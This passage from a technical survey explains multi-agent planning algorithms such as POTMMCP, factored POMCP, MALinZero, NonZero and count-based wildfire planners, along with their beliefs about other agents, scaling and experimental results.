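2. Draw a policy for the planning agent from the meta-policy's replies to the other agent's policy.
3. While the simulation is inside the tree, choose the planning agent's actions by PUCT and sample the other agent's actions from its policy.
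4. At a new node, estimate the value with the value network that belongs to the policy drawn in step 2. If that policy has no value network, run a rollout.
5. Pass the return back up the path, and average the drawn policy's action probabilities into the suggestions stored at each node.

In Go, a program can compute PUCT's suggestions once for each node, because the board is fully visible. A new node in POTMMCP contains a single particle, so its first suggestions reflect one guess about the other agent. With more visits, they approach

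$$P(a_i\mid h_i)=\sum_{\pi_j} b(\pi_j\mid h_i)\sum_{\pi_i}\sigma(\pi_i\mid\pi_j)\,\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

where $b(\pi_j\mid h_i)$ is the belief that the other agent follows $\pi_j$. Suppose that at some point a cautious or moderate driver would brake and a reckless one would drive on. If the planning agent is certain that the other driver is cautious, driving on gets a probability of 0.625. If it is 80% sure that the other driver is reckless, the probability falls to 0.21. The search therefore changes its focus as it learns whom it is dealing with.

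With enough simulations, the value at the root comes as close as desired to the best the agent can achieve against these types, given their prior probabilities. The proof first shows that every plan has the same value in the game as in the POMDP described above. It then applies Silver and Veness's argument for POMCP, so it has the same gap as theirs. The proof also requires a large enough exploration constant and a positive probability for every action, which POTMMCP ensures by mixing its suggestions with a uniform distribution.

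The best plan in this sense includes finding out which type the other agent is. A car might edge into the junction to see whether the other driver stops, which would show that the driver is cautious rather than reckless.

The guarantee holds only if the other agent's policy is in the set and stays fixed. An agent that learns during the game still has a fixed policy if that policy specifies how it will respond to everything it may experience.

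### Results against known policies

The researchers tested POTMMCP on three grid games. In Driving, cars have to reach their destinations without crashing. Pursuit-Evasion is the same evader and pursuer game used to test I-NTMCP. In Predator-Prey, several predators must work together to surround each prey. The largest version of this game has four predators and about $10^{14}$ states.

POTMMCP was compared mainly with I-POMCP-PF, a version of Kakarlapudi and colleagues' planner that has no messages and includes a belief over types. Both planners had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per action. POTMMCP scored higher in every game with the same planning time, and in two games it matched an agent that was told the other agent's type and followed the best reply in the set.

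After 20 seconds, POTMMCP's trees were about 13 steps deep, while I-POMCP-PF's were about 5. The extra depth mattered most for the evader, because its early choice of route determines whether the pursuer will see it much later.

I-POMCP-PF did worse when it used the value networks in place of random rollouts, so the networks alone did not produce the improvement. Often the only difference between two good actions is that one reaches the goal a step later, which lowers its value by 1% at the discount used here. If returns range from 0 to 1 and $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$, UCT's exploration bonus stays above 0.01 until the planner has tried an action about 250,000 times, so UCT barely distinguishes the two. PUCT favours the action that the suggesting policy prefers, even when the estimated values are almost equal.

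The choice of suggesting policy also mattered. The best single policy in the set did about as well as the meta-policy, but the worst did much worse, and there was no obvious way to tell beforehand which was which. A temperature of 0.25 had the highest average score, though the differences between temperatures were not significant.

POTMMCP still did well with 15 types instead of four or five. Each simulation draws one type, so a larger set of types doesn't make a simulation take longer. But the belief needs more particles to cover more types, unless many of them behave alike.

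In the four-predator game, the other three predators always shared one of five policies, so the planner had only five possible teams to consider. If each predator could have used any of the five, there would have been 125 combinations.

In an appendix, the researchers tested POTMMCP against policies outside the set, which they trained in the same way as the originals but from different random starting points. POTMMCP still beat I-POMCP-PF, but its returns were significantly lower than against policies in the set.

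### A broader test of known and unknown agents

In 2025, Schwartz and colleagues examined this weakness in more detail using their POSGGym library. They compared six methods in five games and played one game from both sides, which made six settings. The planning agent faced one other agent in each setting.

The experiments used two populations of five or six policies for each setting. Each method planned or trained with one population and was then tested with agents from either that population or the other. The model of the environment was always correct, so any drop in performance with the unfamiliar population came from wrong assumptions about the other agent.

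| Setting | Incentives | Possible starting states | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Reaching | shared | 1 | 5 rule-based | 6 rule-based |
| Driving | mixed | 9 | 5 rule-based | 5 trained |
| Level-Based Foraging | mixed | 5,000,000 | 5 rule-based | 5 trained |
| Predator-Prey | shared | 64 | 3 rule-based, 2 trained | 6 trained |
| Pursuit-Evasion, as pursuer | opposed | 3 | 6 trained | 6 trained |
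| Pursuit-Evasion, as evader | opposed | 1 | 6 trained | 6 trained |

The third column gives the number of states that remain possible after the agent's first observation. The methods differed in how they modelled the other agent and in what guided their search.

| Method | Model of the other agent | Guide for the search |
|---|---|---|
| POMCP | acts at random | none; UCT with random rollouts |
| I-NTMCP | plans at level 1 | none; UCT with random rollouts |
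| IPOMCP | follows a policy from the given population | none; UCT with random rollouts |
| POTMMCP | follows a policy from the given population | meta-policy |
| Learning alone | none; trained against the given population | no search |
| Learning plus search | follows a policy from the given population | the trained policy |

IPOMCP is the simplest type-based planner here. Its original versions used a single policy computed with an I-POMDP solver for the other agent. Schwartz and colleagues replaced this policy with the population. The last method is POTMMCP with its meta-policy replaced by a policy trained with reinforcement learning against the whole population.

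The search methods were given 0.1, 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds per action. The number of particles also grew with search time, from 12 at the shortest setting to 2,320 at the longest. With 12 particles, the initial belief has a 7% chance of omitting the true type if there are five equally likely types, and an 11% chance if there are six. The effects of a longer search and a better belief are therefore hard to separate.

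### When the other agent comes from the known population

Against the same population used in planning, combining learning and search did better on average than either alone, given enough search time. Learning alone outperformed the pure planners at shorter search times, but POTMMCP caught up at 20 seconds. POTMMCP beat learning in Driving and Predator-Prey, and matched it in Cooperative Reaching and when playing the pursuer.

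Training each learned policy took up to 48 hours on 32 processors and a graphics card. In the same time, a planner using 20 seconds per action could play about 170 episodes of 50 steps. Training is therefore worthwhile for an agent that will play many times. POTMMCP also needed some training, since many of the types in its set were trained networks.

Search helped most in situations that rarely came up in training. In Driving, the learned policy crashed in 4.14% of episodes, and adding search reduced this to 0.46%. IPOMCP crashed in 0.98% of episodes and POTMMCP in 0.12%. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that planning lets the agent find a good action in an unfamiliar situation, while the learned policy has to rely on what it learned in training.

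As the evader, the pure planners never matched the learned policy, even though they knew the starting state exactly. The evader has to travel a long way without being seen, and a search that does not reach the goal finds only plans for hiding, so the planners' episodes were much longer. The role was also hard to learn, taking ten times as many training steps as the pursuer's. Search on top of the learned policy improved with more time, which suggests that a good learned policy can make up for a short lookahead.

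Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents of different levels collect food and some items take more than one agent to collect, was the exception. The combined method got worse as it searched longer, even though its model of the other agent was correct. There are about five million possible starting states, and the planner had at most 2,320 particles. If the starting states are equally likely, the chance that the particles include the true one is less than one in 2,000. Many features of the state never change during an episode, so this particle deprivation is permanent.

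In the combined method, the belief never gave the true state a probability above 0.04. Early in a search, PUCT's choices stay close to the learned policy, which does not depend on the particles. As visits accumulate, PUCT relies more on estimated values, which come from simulations of the wrong states. A longer search therefore moved the agent away from a good policy and toward a plan for those wrong states.

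### When the agent is unfamiliar

Every method did worse against the other population. Adding search to the learned policy lowered its score in four of six settings. Pure planners did no better than learning alone in five of the six settings, and in some they did worse. More search time no longer helped consistently, and the combined method's average score across all settings fell slightly as its search time increased.

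Wrong models of the other agent also made the planner's beliefs about the state less accurate. The planner gave the true state a lower probability when it faced an unfamiliar agent in every game except Level-Based Foraging, where those beliefs were poor anyway.

The Tiger problem shows how one error leads to the other. Suppose the planning agent models the doors, the growls and the tiger correctly, but its set contains only the patient player and the real player is hasty. The agent hears a growl from the left, then a creak, then another growl from the left. No patient player opens a door that early, so the agent dismisses the creak and treats both growls as evidence of where the tiger is now. It believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left and opens the right door, expecting a reward of +6.7. In fact the hasty player moved the tiger, so only the last growl is evidence of its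 current position. The correct probability is 0.85, which makes the expected reward for opening the right door −6.5.

A learned policy can also make mistakes with an unfamiliar player, but it does not build an explicit belief that a long search can exploit. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this difference, along with neural networks' tendency to generalize, explains why learning alone lost less.

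The size of these losses depends on the populations. In Driving, for example, a planner prepared for rule-based drivers was tested with trained ones, and a larger or more varied planning population might have reduced the gap. The researchers expect their main conclusions to hold for other populations, because the same methods were tested with the same agents in both conditions and belief accuracy fell along with the scores.

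### Nested planning in the same test

I-NTMCP and POMCP generally did worse than the other methods. Neither uses the given population, so Schwartz and colleagues tested them only against unfamiliar agents. The comparison with POTMMCP is uneven because POTMMCP also had trained policies to guide its search. IPOMCP is a fairer comparison because it uses the same selection rule and random rollouts as I-NTMCP and POMCP. Its set of policies did not include the other agent's policy either, but a few sensible policies seem to have been a better model of that agent than random play or a level-1 planner.

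The researchers give two reasons for I-NTMCP's poor results. It divides its simulations among several trees, three at level 2, so in 20 seconds the top tree gets about as many simulations as an undivided search would run in seven. The other agents also did not reason recursively during play, so modeling them as recursive reasoners brought little benefit.

The second reason needs some qualification, because training had built levels of reasoning into some of the agents. For one Pursuit-Evasion population, Schwartz and colleagues trained a level-0 policy against a random player, a level-1 policy against level 0, and so on up to level 4. They then trained a sixth policy against all of these. They published the returns for every pairing, and the table below averages those for levels 0 to 4 over the two roles.

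| Player's level compared with the opponent's | Average return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One below | −0.72 | −0.96 to −0.52 |
| Same | 0 | −0.43 to 0.43 |
| One above | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.96 |
| Two above | 0.08 | −0.34 to 0.40 |
| Three above | −0.36 | −0.52 to −0.16 |

Being one level above the opponent is a large advantage in this game, but being two levels above gives almost none, and a player three levels above loses on average. The trained level-2 policies scored 0.72 and 0.85 against level 1, but their average score across all five levels was almost exactly zero.

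I-NTMCP at level 2 always models its opponent as level 1, and only one of the six policies in this population roughly fits that assumption. Even a perfect level-2 planner might therefore have gained little here. The study shows that committing to a single level hurts performance when the opponent's level is unknown, but it does not test how well I-NTMCP performs against the assumed opponent. A type-based planner can include a policy for each level and infer from the opponent's behaviour which one the opponent is using.

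### Improving the set

A planner can benefit from a better prior even when it already considers the true possibility. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) measured this in a card game where the opponent's deck is hidden. Against an opponent that does not search, the search agent won 50.5% of games when it treated the possible decks as equally likely, 56.6% with a more informed prior, and 59.6% when it knew the exact deck. A deck is simpler than a policy, but the planner uses its belief about either one to sample the situations it simulates.

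If the set may be missing the right policy, the planning agent can revise the set between games. *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces* (Chen, Doshi and Zeng, 2015) presents an algorithm for this, OPIAM, which keeps a working set of three to ten models drawn from a library of 50 or 100. The planning agent uses the working set to play about 100 games against the same agent, and infers from its own observations what that other agent probably did at each step. OPIAM then replaces the model that explains the games worst with the library model whose actions best match the inferred ones.

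In the Tiger problem and a larger drone problem, the true model almost always entered the working set if the library contained it. When the library lacked the true model, rewards were lower and rose less steadily, but OPIAM still beat the methods it was compared with. Chen and colleagues suggest that a combination of wrong models can partly replace the right one. With the small working set, planning six steps ahead in the drone problem took 106 seconds, compared with 2,973 for a method that compressed the whole library. Playing 100 games against the same opponent is practical for a robot that faces that opponent all season, but not for a car, which usually meets another driver only once.

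*RecBayes* (2025) uses a recurrent Bayesian learning method to prepare an agent for unfamiliar teams. Unlike some earlier methods for hidden states, it never requires the agent to see the states or its teammates' actions, even during training. It is designed for very large state and observation spaces.

An agent can also plan for its model being wrong. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), the agent plans against a known, imperfect opponent but assumes a small probability that the real opponent will do as much damage as possible. The agent can then exploit the mistakes it expects without becoming too exposed if they do not occur. This suits competitive games better than ad hoc teamwork, where a teammate is unlikely to do as much damage as it can.

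None of these methods removes a basic weakness of a belief over fixed types, which is that it can become certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the set contains one driver who yields 90% of the time and another who yields 20% of the time, while the real driver yields half the time. After 20 encounters in which the driver yielded ten times, the second type explains the record better by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.9\times 0.1}\right)^{10}\approx 315$$

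A planner that initially gave each type equal probability now assigns 99.7% to the second type. It predicts that the driver will yield one time in five, but the true rate is one in two. Further encounters will usually push the probability of the second type even higher.

Counting the opponent's choices at each decision would give the right answer here, but hidden information often makes this impossible. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that a player who cannot see the opponent's cards may not know which decision the opponent was facing, and so cannot keep a tally for each one. The paper also reports that existing methods fail to model even an unchanging opponent accurately in small two-player games.

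*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) offers two remedies. The first fits a mixture of the strategies in a library. A mixture with a weight of 3/7 on the first type and 4/7 on the second would match the driver above, because it yields exactly half the time. The second reconstructs a complete strategy from the observations and needs no suitable library. With enough exploration, the reconstructed strategy eventually predicts everything the player can observe, and so does the mixture if the library can represent the opponent. The player must therefore sometimes choose moves for what they reveal about the opponent rather than for their immediate reward. The analysis covers one opponent whose strategy does not change. With several unknown opponents, the probability of each observation depends on the product of their strategies, so a search for the best fit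 may settle on a poor one.

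## How the cost grows with the number of agents

Most of the experiments so far had only one other agent. Adding more makes planning harder, in ways that depend on whether the planner controls the extra agents or only predicts them.

A planner that controls a whole team has to choose a joint action. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. The number of joint observations grows in the same way. The table assumes that each agent receives one of three observations at every step.

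| Agents | Joint actions | Joint observations | Branches per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 |
| 4 | 625 | 81 | 50,625 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 6,561 | 2.6 billion |

With eight agents, POMCP needs 390,625 simulations just to try every joint action once at the root. Its belief estimate also becomes less accurate as agents are added, because it keeps only the particles that reproduce what every agent observed. If each agent's simulated observation independently matches the real one with probability 0.7, all the observations match 24% of the time for a team of four and less than 3% of the time for a team of ten.

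An agent that controls only itself still has five actions and three observations, so its tree has 15 branches per step regardless of how many other agents there are. But its belief has to cover the other agents' possible histories. Each of them has 225 after two steps, so three other agents have 11.4 million combinations. If their policies are also unknown, the number of possibilities grows further.

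Simulations also slow down, because each step requires an action from every agent. If the planner already has the other agents' policies, the time per step grows in proportion to the number of agents. If it predicts their actions by nested search, the extra agents add computation at every nesting level.

### Complexity classes

Solving a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description, and that every other problem solvable within such a memory limit can be translated into a POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that solving a Dec-POMDP, in which team members must act on their separate observations, is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, and no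 algorithm can solve all instances of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

In the two-player Tiger problem, a three-step plan for one player consists of 43 choices among three actions, so there are $3^{86}$, or about $10^{41}$, possible pairs of plans. Adding a fourth step increases each player's choices to 259.

The problem is NEXP-complete with just two agents, and adding a third makes it larger but doesn't put it in a harder class. If the agents share all their observations, the problem is a POMDP again. However, complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem's description, and a table with an entry for every joint action grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also describe the worst case, whereas in many real teams each agent directly affects only a few others, which a planner can exploit.

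### Local averages for a commanded team

Amato and Oliehoek's factored-value POMCP, a planner for teams that share their observations freely, uses a coordination graph, which connects each pair of agents that affect each other directly. In one of their test problems, firefighters stand in a line, each between two houses. A fire shrinks faster when more agents fight it, regardless of which agents they are. Each firefighter therefore needs to coordinate directly only with the neighbours who can reach the same houses.

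Ten firefighters with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Their graph has nine pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of actions, so the planner can store 81 averages at a node instead of 59,049. Each average is the whole team's mean return over all simulations in which that pair chose that combination, whatever the others did. Every simulation updates nine averages, one for each pair. If the agents act at random, each combination comes up about once in nine simulations.

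To select a joint action at history $h$, the planner maximizes the sum of the local UCT scores:

$$\sum_{e}\left[Q_e(h,a_e)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N(h)+1)}{N(h,a_e)}}\right]$$

Here $e$ runs over the pairs in the graph, $a_e$ is the pair's part of the joint action, $Q_e$ is the average stored for it, and $N(h,a_e)$ is the number of times the pair has tried $a_e$.

The planner finds the maximum by variable elimination, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Starting at one end of the line, it finds the first agent's best action for each possible action of the second, and records that action and its score. It then removes the first agent and does the same for the second agent given the third. When only one agent is left, the planner picks that agent's best action and looks up the others' actions in its records. For four agents with five actions each,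 it examines 80 scores instead of 625.

If the agents form a line, with each one affecting only its neighbors, the work of variable elimination grows in proportion to the number of agents. In a denser graph, the planner has to consider several agents together before it can eliminate one, and the work grows exponentially with the size of that group. If every agent affects every other, variable elimination saves no work over checking every joint action.

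Local averages reduce the number of actions to compare, but the tree still branches on joint observations, and ten firefighters with two possible observations each have 1,024 joint observations. Amato and Oliehoek's second version therefore gives each pair its own tree, which contains only that pair's actions and observations. This reduces the branches at each step from about 60 million in the full tree to 36 in a pair's tree. All the trees grow from the same simulations, which return to the same local histories much more often. This improves the averages and leaves more particles at each node, although the simulations run no faster.

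With four firefighters and ten steps, plain POMCP did badly with few simulations but best with many. Local trees found a good plan after very few simulations and then stopped improving. Local averages in a single tree also started well and ended close to POMCP. With ten firefighters, POMCP did only slightly better than random actions, and both factored versions did much better.

The other test used larger groups, in a grid of sensors that track a moving target. Eight sensors formed four overlapping groups of five, which requires 972 local averages instead of one for each of the 6,561 joint actions. Both factored versions beat POMCP, which took more than ten minutes per episode with 10,000 simulations per step. However, local trees seemed to settle on a poor plan because a group's own history no longer showed where the target had been.

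The agents can plan without a central computer. One agent can compute the joint action and broadcast it, or every agent can run the same search with the same random numbers and carry out its own part of the result.

### When local averages mislead

A pair's average includes the returns from other pairs, and this can distort the choice of an agent that belongs to two pairs. Suppose the middle one of three firefighters forms a pair with each neighbour and can go to a large fire or a small one. If the middle firefighter goes to the large fire, each pair earns 10 if the neighbour goes there too and 0 otherwise. If the middle firefighter goes to the small fire, each pair earns 8 whatever the neighbour does. The best plan is for all three to fight the large fire, for a total of 20. The table shows what the planner stores if the neighbours have gone to the large fire in half of the simulations.

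| Middle agent | Neighbour | What this pair earns | Stored average for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fire | joins | 10 | 15 |
| Large fire | stays away | 0 | 5 |
| Small fire | either | 8 | 16 |

The first average is 15 because the other pair earns only 5 on average when its neighbour acts at random. Adding the best averages for both pairs gives 30 for the large fire and 32 for the small one, so the planner chooses the small fire and earns 16. The ranking becomes correct once the neighbours join in more than 60% of the simulations in which the middle agent picks the large fire. UCT would probably pass that threshold, because 15 is more than 5 and it would therefore learn to send the neighbours to the large fire too.

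Amato and Oliehoek prove conditions under which such errors stay small, assuming that the true value is a sum of local values plus noise. If no agent belongs to two groups, and the search samples each group's actions independently, the method finds the best joint action in the limit. If groups overlap, the loss is small as long as the shared agents' choices make little difference to the neighbouring groups. In the example, those choices make a large difference. The proofs do not cover UCT's exploration, which does not sample the groups independently.

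Local trees have weaker theoretical support. The return a pair of agents can expect after a given local history depends on what the rest of the team has seen and done, which changes as the search proceeds. Amato and Oliehoek show that the value estimates may therefore never converge, but they point out that many learning methods with the same theoretical problem work well in practice.

### Beliefs for dozens of agents

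To choose a useful joint action, the planner must also keep track of the state. With 64 agents, if each agent's simulated observation independently matches the real one with probability 0.7, rejection sampling would need about eight billion draws for every particle it keeps. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by combining local averages with particles weighted by likelihood, like those in POMCPOW.

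Weighting alone is not enough for a large team because a particle's weight is a product with one factor for each agent, so a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight. The planners with local trees therefore keep a separate set of particles for each pair of agents and weight the particles only by that pair's observations. Each simulation draws its starting state from one of these sets, more often from sets whose particles fit the pair's observations well.

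The separate sets cannot combine evidence from different pairs. If two Tiger players in different pairs each hear a growl from the left, each pair's set assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. Any mixture of the two sets also gives 0.85, but the correct probability given both growls is 0.97.

Galesloot and colleagues also adapted Sparse-PFT, a single-agent planner whose nodes are sets of weighted particles. It allows a fixed number of branches below each action, so more observations do not widen the tree. But it still tries every joint action, and with many agents it either ran out of memory or produced poor estimates. Adding local averages fixed both problems.

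The new planners handled up to 64 firefighters and six RockSample rovers, compared with ten and two in earlier work. With two actions each, 64 firefighters have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ joint actions but only 252 local averages. The planners had five seconds per step for the firefighters and 15 for the rovers. Planners without local averages could not run with more than 20 firefighters or five rovers, though they did as well or better with few agents. Among the planners with local averages, those based on POMCP generally beat those based on Sparse-PFT.

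Because the rovers move, the set of rovers that need to coordinate with each other changes during an episode. The experiments nevertheless used a fixed graph that connected the rovers in pairs or in a line. The graph left out some real interactions but still helped when there were many rovers, presumably because a rough estimate of each action is better than almost no estimate.

Results also depended on how the planner searched for the best joint action. Variable elimination worked best for the rovers, but an approximate method called max-plus earned much higher returns for the firefighters. Both can be too slow when a graph has many agents and many connections. *Scaling Online Planning for MPOMDPs with Many Agents* (Galesloot, 2024) addresses this by keeping only enough connections to link all the agents without loops.

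It is less clear how to add local averages to DESPOT or AdaOPS. Both planners create a branch for every action when they expand a node, and with 64 firefighters there are too many joint actions to expand even one node.

### Learning how actions combine

*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) simplifies the team's return further by treating it as a sum of contributions, one from each agent, that each depend only on that agent's action. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions but only 80 possible contributions. Each simulation gives the sum of eight contributions, and the planner fits all 80 to these sums. It can weight the fitting errors so that it is less likely to underestimate a good joint action.

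The exploration bonus depends on how often the planner has tried each individual action, so a joint action it has never tried can have a small bonus if it has often tried all the individual actions in it. If returns really are sums of separate contributions, the total loss from choosing inferior actions grows with the number of contributions rather than the number of joint actions.

A sum of each agent's separate contribution cannot represent cases where two agents should change their actions together but not separately. Suppose two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Starting from A, either agent loses 5 by switching alone, so adding the separate contributions favors staying with A.

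Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NonZero*, address this case by scoring changes that two agents make at once. The interaction between the two switches is

$$8 - 0 - 0 + 5 = 13$$

which is the value of switching together, minus the values of the two separate switches, plus the starting value. Adding the two losses of 5 gives a net gain of 3, so switching together is worthwhile. For eight agents with ten actions each, there are 72 ways to change one agent's action and 2,268 ways to change two. The planner samples some of these changes and keeps a small set of candidate joint actions at each node.

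NonZero's search is guaranteed to approach a joint action that no change by one or two agents would improve much. It may miss a better joint action that requires three agents to change at once.

NonZero may also be unreliable in the two-agent case. It ranks its candidates by a fitted function that always increases with a sum of per-agent scores. If the function correctly rates each switch to B as bad on its own, the sum must be lower still when both agents switch, so the function ranks the best joint action last.

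The experiments do not test this. In the matrix games that both papers use, the team's reward is the sum of the chosen actions' numbers. The "non-linear" version only adds random noise, so two agents never need to change their actions together. The table gives results for eight agents with ten actions each. MAZero is an earlier planner that searches over a sample of joint actions.

| Reward | Steps | MAZero | MALinZero | NonZero |
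|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000 | 618.8 | 637.1 | 641.3 |
| Sum | 2,000 | 692.7 | 705.2 | 712.4 |
| Sum plus noise | 1,000 | 615.2 | 630.1 | 637.2 |
| Sum plus noise | 2,000 | 672.3 | 693.4 | 697.1 |

NonZero scored 3–4% higher than MAZero and about 1% higher than MALinZero. The lead over MALinZero is smaller than the reported spread of about 16 points in each score.

The results in StarCraft were stronger. On three maps, MALinZero won more than 95% of battles and NonZero won more than 96%, and both learned with 50–70% fewer steps than MAZero. On some harder maps with random starting positions and mixed units, both nearly doubled the best previous win rate.

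StarCraft units see only part of the map, but neither NonZero nor MALinZero keeps a belief about the rest. NonZero compresses each agent's four latest observations into a list of numbers (an encoding), and a trained network predicts how the encodings change after each joint action. MALinZero also works from an encoding of past observations. Both searches combine the encodings of all the agents, so they plan for a team whose members share their observations.

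Their trees have no separate branches for different observations. In the Tiger problem, such a search would predict a single situation after listening, so it could not plan to open one door after a growl from the left and the other after a growl from the right. Any value it assigned to listening would have to come from the trained value network. Four observations are also too few when hearing is only 65% accurate, because the best policy is then to keep listening until one side has five more growls than the other.

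### Solving small games in advance

A planner for opposing teams can also break the problem into smaller games. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) presents a planner for games in which pursuers try to catch evaders before they reach an exit. Before play begins, the planner computes Nash equilibria for one pursuer against one evader and for two pursuers against one evader. This gives it a policy and a value for every position in those small games.

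During play, the planner searches over joint actions for both teams. It considers moves from the small-game policies, moves along shortest paths, and some random moves. At the leaves of the tree, it divides the agents into small groups and adds up the values of their games. The small games treat each group as independent, but the search over joint actions restores some coordination between them.

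The largest test used a 200-node map from the board game Scotland Yard. Solving the game with two pursuers and one evader took about six and a half hours, and the planner then needed about half a second per move. Kumar and colleagues scored each method against the evader route that was worst for it, with 1 meaning that the pursuers always stopped the evader. The new planner scored 0.73, while the small-game policies without search scored 0.27. Without the solution to the two-against-one game, the planner's score fell to 0.15.

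Two trained methods scored 0.05 and 0.00 in the same test, although they scored 0.97 and 0.98 against evaders that took the shortest path to an exit, the kind they had trained against.

The planner can handle several evaders, but the comparison used only one. More importantly, every agent sees all the positions. If positions were hidden, the small games would have to be solved for every belief instead of every position, and they might be too large to solve exactly. Kumar and colleagues leave hidden information to future work.

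### Counting actions instead of agents

*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, by Adam Eck and colleagues, presents a planner for an agent that acts among many others without controlling them, a case that none of the previous planners handles. The planner builds on I-POMDP Lite. The paper tests it on the wildfire problem that Kakarlapudi and colleagues later used to study messages, but with up to 50 agents and no communication.

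In a wildfire, what matters is how many agents fight each fire, not which ones. The planner can therefore replace the joint action with a count of how many agents take each action. For $n$ agents with $m$ actions, the number of possible counts is

$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, but only 70 possible sets of counts of how many agents take each action. Fifty agents with four actions each have $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ joint actions and 23,426 sets of counts.

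If the agents are of different kinds, the planner needs separate counts for each kind. In the experiments, some agents were helicopters, which were twice as effective as ground firefighters. With 25 agents of each kind and four actions, there are about 10.7 million sets of counts. The saving disappears if every agent is different. A driver at a junction, for example, needs to know which car is about to pull out, not just how many nearby cars are.

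Agents can also leave to recharge without being seen. If the state recorded whether each of 40 neighbours was present, the number of possible states would grow by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Eck and colleagues put this information in the model of each neighbour instead, so the models grow only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

### Modelling a sample of neighbours

A planning agent that counts actions must still predict what each neighbour will do. To reduce this work, Eck and colleagues borrow a method from opinion polling. The agent models a random sample of each kind of neighbour and works out what fraction of the sample would take each action. It then uses these fractions as probabilities when it draws actions for the whole group. The agent chooses its sample when it joins and keeps modelling the same neighbours.

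Suppose there are $N$ neighbours of one kind, and the agent wants each estimated fraction to be within $e$ of the true one. It must model at least

$$n \ge \frac{N q^2}{N-1+q^2}, \qquad q = \frac{t}{2e}$$

of them, where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2 for 95% confidence. With 50 neighbours and an allowed error of 0.1, it needs to model 34. For an error of 0.2, the researchers give 18, although the formula comes to 18.1 and so strictly requires 19.

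Rearranging the formula gives the error for a sample of a given size:

$$e = \frac{t}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

In a large population, the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The paper's text gives $\sqrt{n}$ instead, which would make larger samples worse, but the formula is clear. A sample of about 100 is enough for an error of 0.1, however many neighbours there are. Sampling therefore reduces computation modestly for a group of 50 and greatly for a group of 10,000.

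A random sample of neighbours can estimate fractions accurately and still miss an important individual. If one neighbour in 50 behaves differently from the rest, a sample of 34 misses it 32% of the time and a sample of 18 misses it 64%. Leaving it out changes the estimated fractions by only two percentage points. This matters little if the neighbour is just one more firefighter, but a great deal if it is the only one that can reach a particular fire.

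Eck and colleagues also bound how much reward the agent can lose by modelling only some neighbours. If the estimated probability of each set of counts is off by at most $\epsilon$, the loss over $k$ steps is at most

$$2\,\epsilon\,|C|\,R_{\max}\left[\gamma^{k-1}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{3\gamma|\Omega|}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

where $|C|$ is the number of sets of counts, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $|\Omega|$ is the number of observations. The bound shows that the loss falls to zero along with the error, but it is too loose to help choose a sample size. With 15,256 sets of counts, the smallest number in the experiments, a discount factor of 0.9 and two observations, an error of one in a million allows a loss of about 17 times the largest reward.

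### Results with up to 50 agents

The experiments used five wildfire maps with 40 to 50 agents. Putting out a small, large or huge fire took at least 10, 20 or 30 agents working together and earned 20, 40 or 60 points, respectively. An agent lost 100 points for fighting a fire that did not exist or trying to fight one without suppressant. The planner had five seconds per decision on four maps and 20 seconds on the most complex one. An earlier offline planner had failed to produce a usable policy after almost a week with only ten agents on the simplest map.

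The new planner earned significantly more than both baselines on four of the five maps. One baseline sent each agent to a random nearby fire, and the other planned as if the state were visible. On the fifth map, the new planner tied with the second baseline, which sent all its agents to a single fire.

Modelling fewer neighbours increased the reward on four maps. Each simulation took less time, so the planner could run more of them, and the better value estimates outweighed the worse predictions. On the simplest map, modelling fewer neighbours lowered the reward because the planner already had time to run enough simulations with every neighbour modelled.

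On one map, part of the improvement came not from speed but from sampling error, which helped the agents settle on a target. The map was symmetrical and had several shared fires. The baseline that assumed a visible state never put out any of them because its agents had no reason to prefer one fire to another. With the new planner, an agent that modelled only some of its neighbours had a slightly uneven view of the situation, which led it to favour one of the fires.

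## Opponents who adapt: search in games with hidden information

The planners described so far search for the best response to a model of the other agents. In a competitive game, an opponent who works out how the planner plays can change their policy to exploit it.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a modified version of rock-paper-scissors. The loser gives the winner one point, or two if either player chose scissors. The best policy for both players is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that mix, every choice scores zero on average.

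Suppose the planner's model has the opponent choosing rock 41% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 19%. The best reply is to play paper every time, which would earn $0.41 - 2 \times 0.19 = 0.03$ points per game. An opponent who notices this can switch to scissors and win two points in every game.

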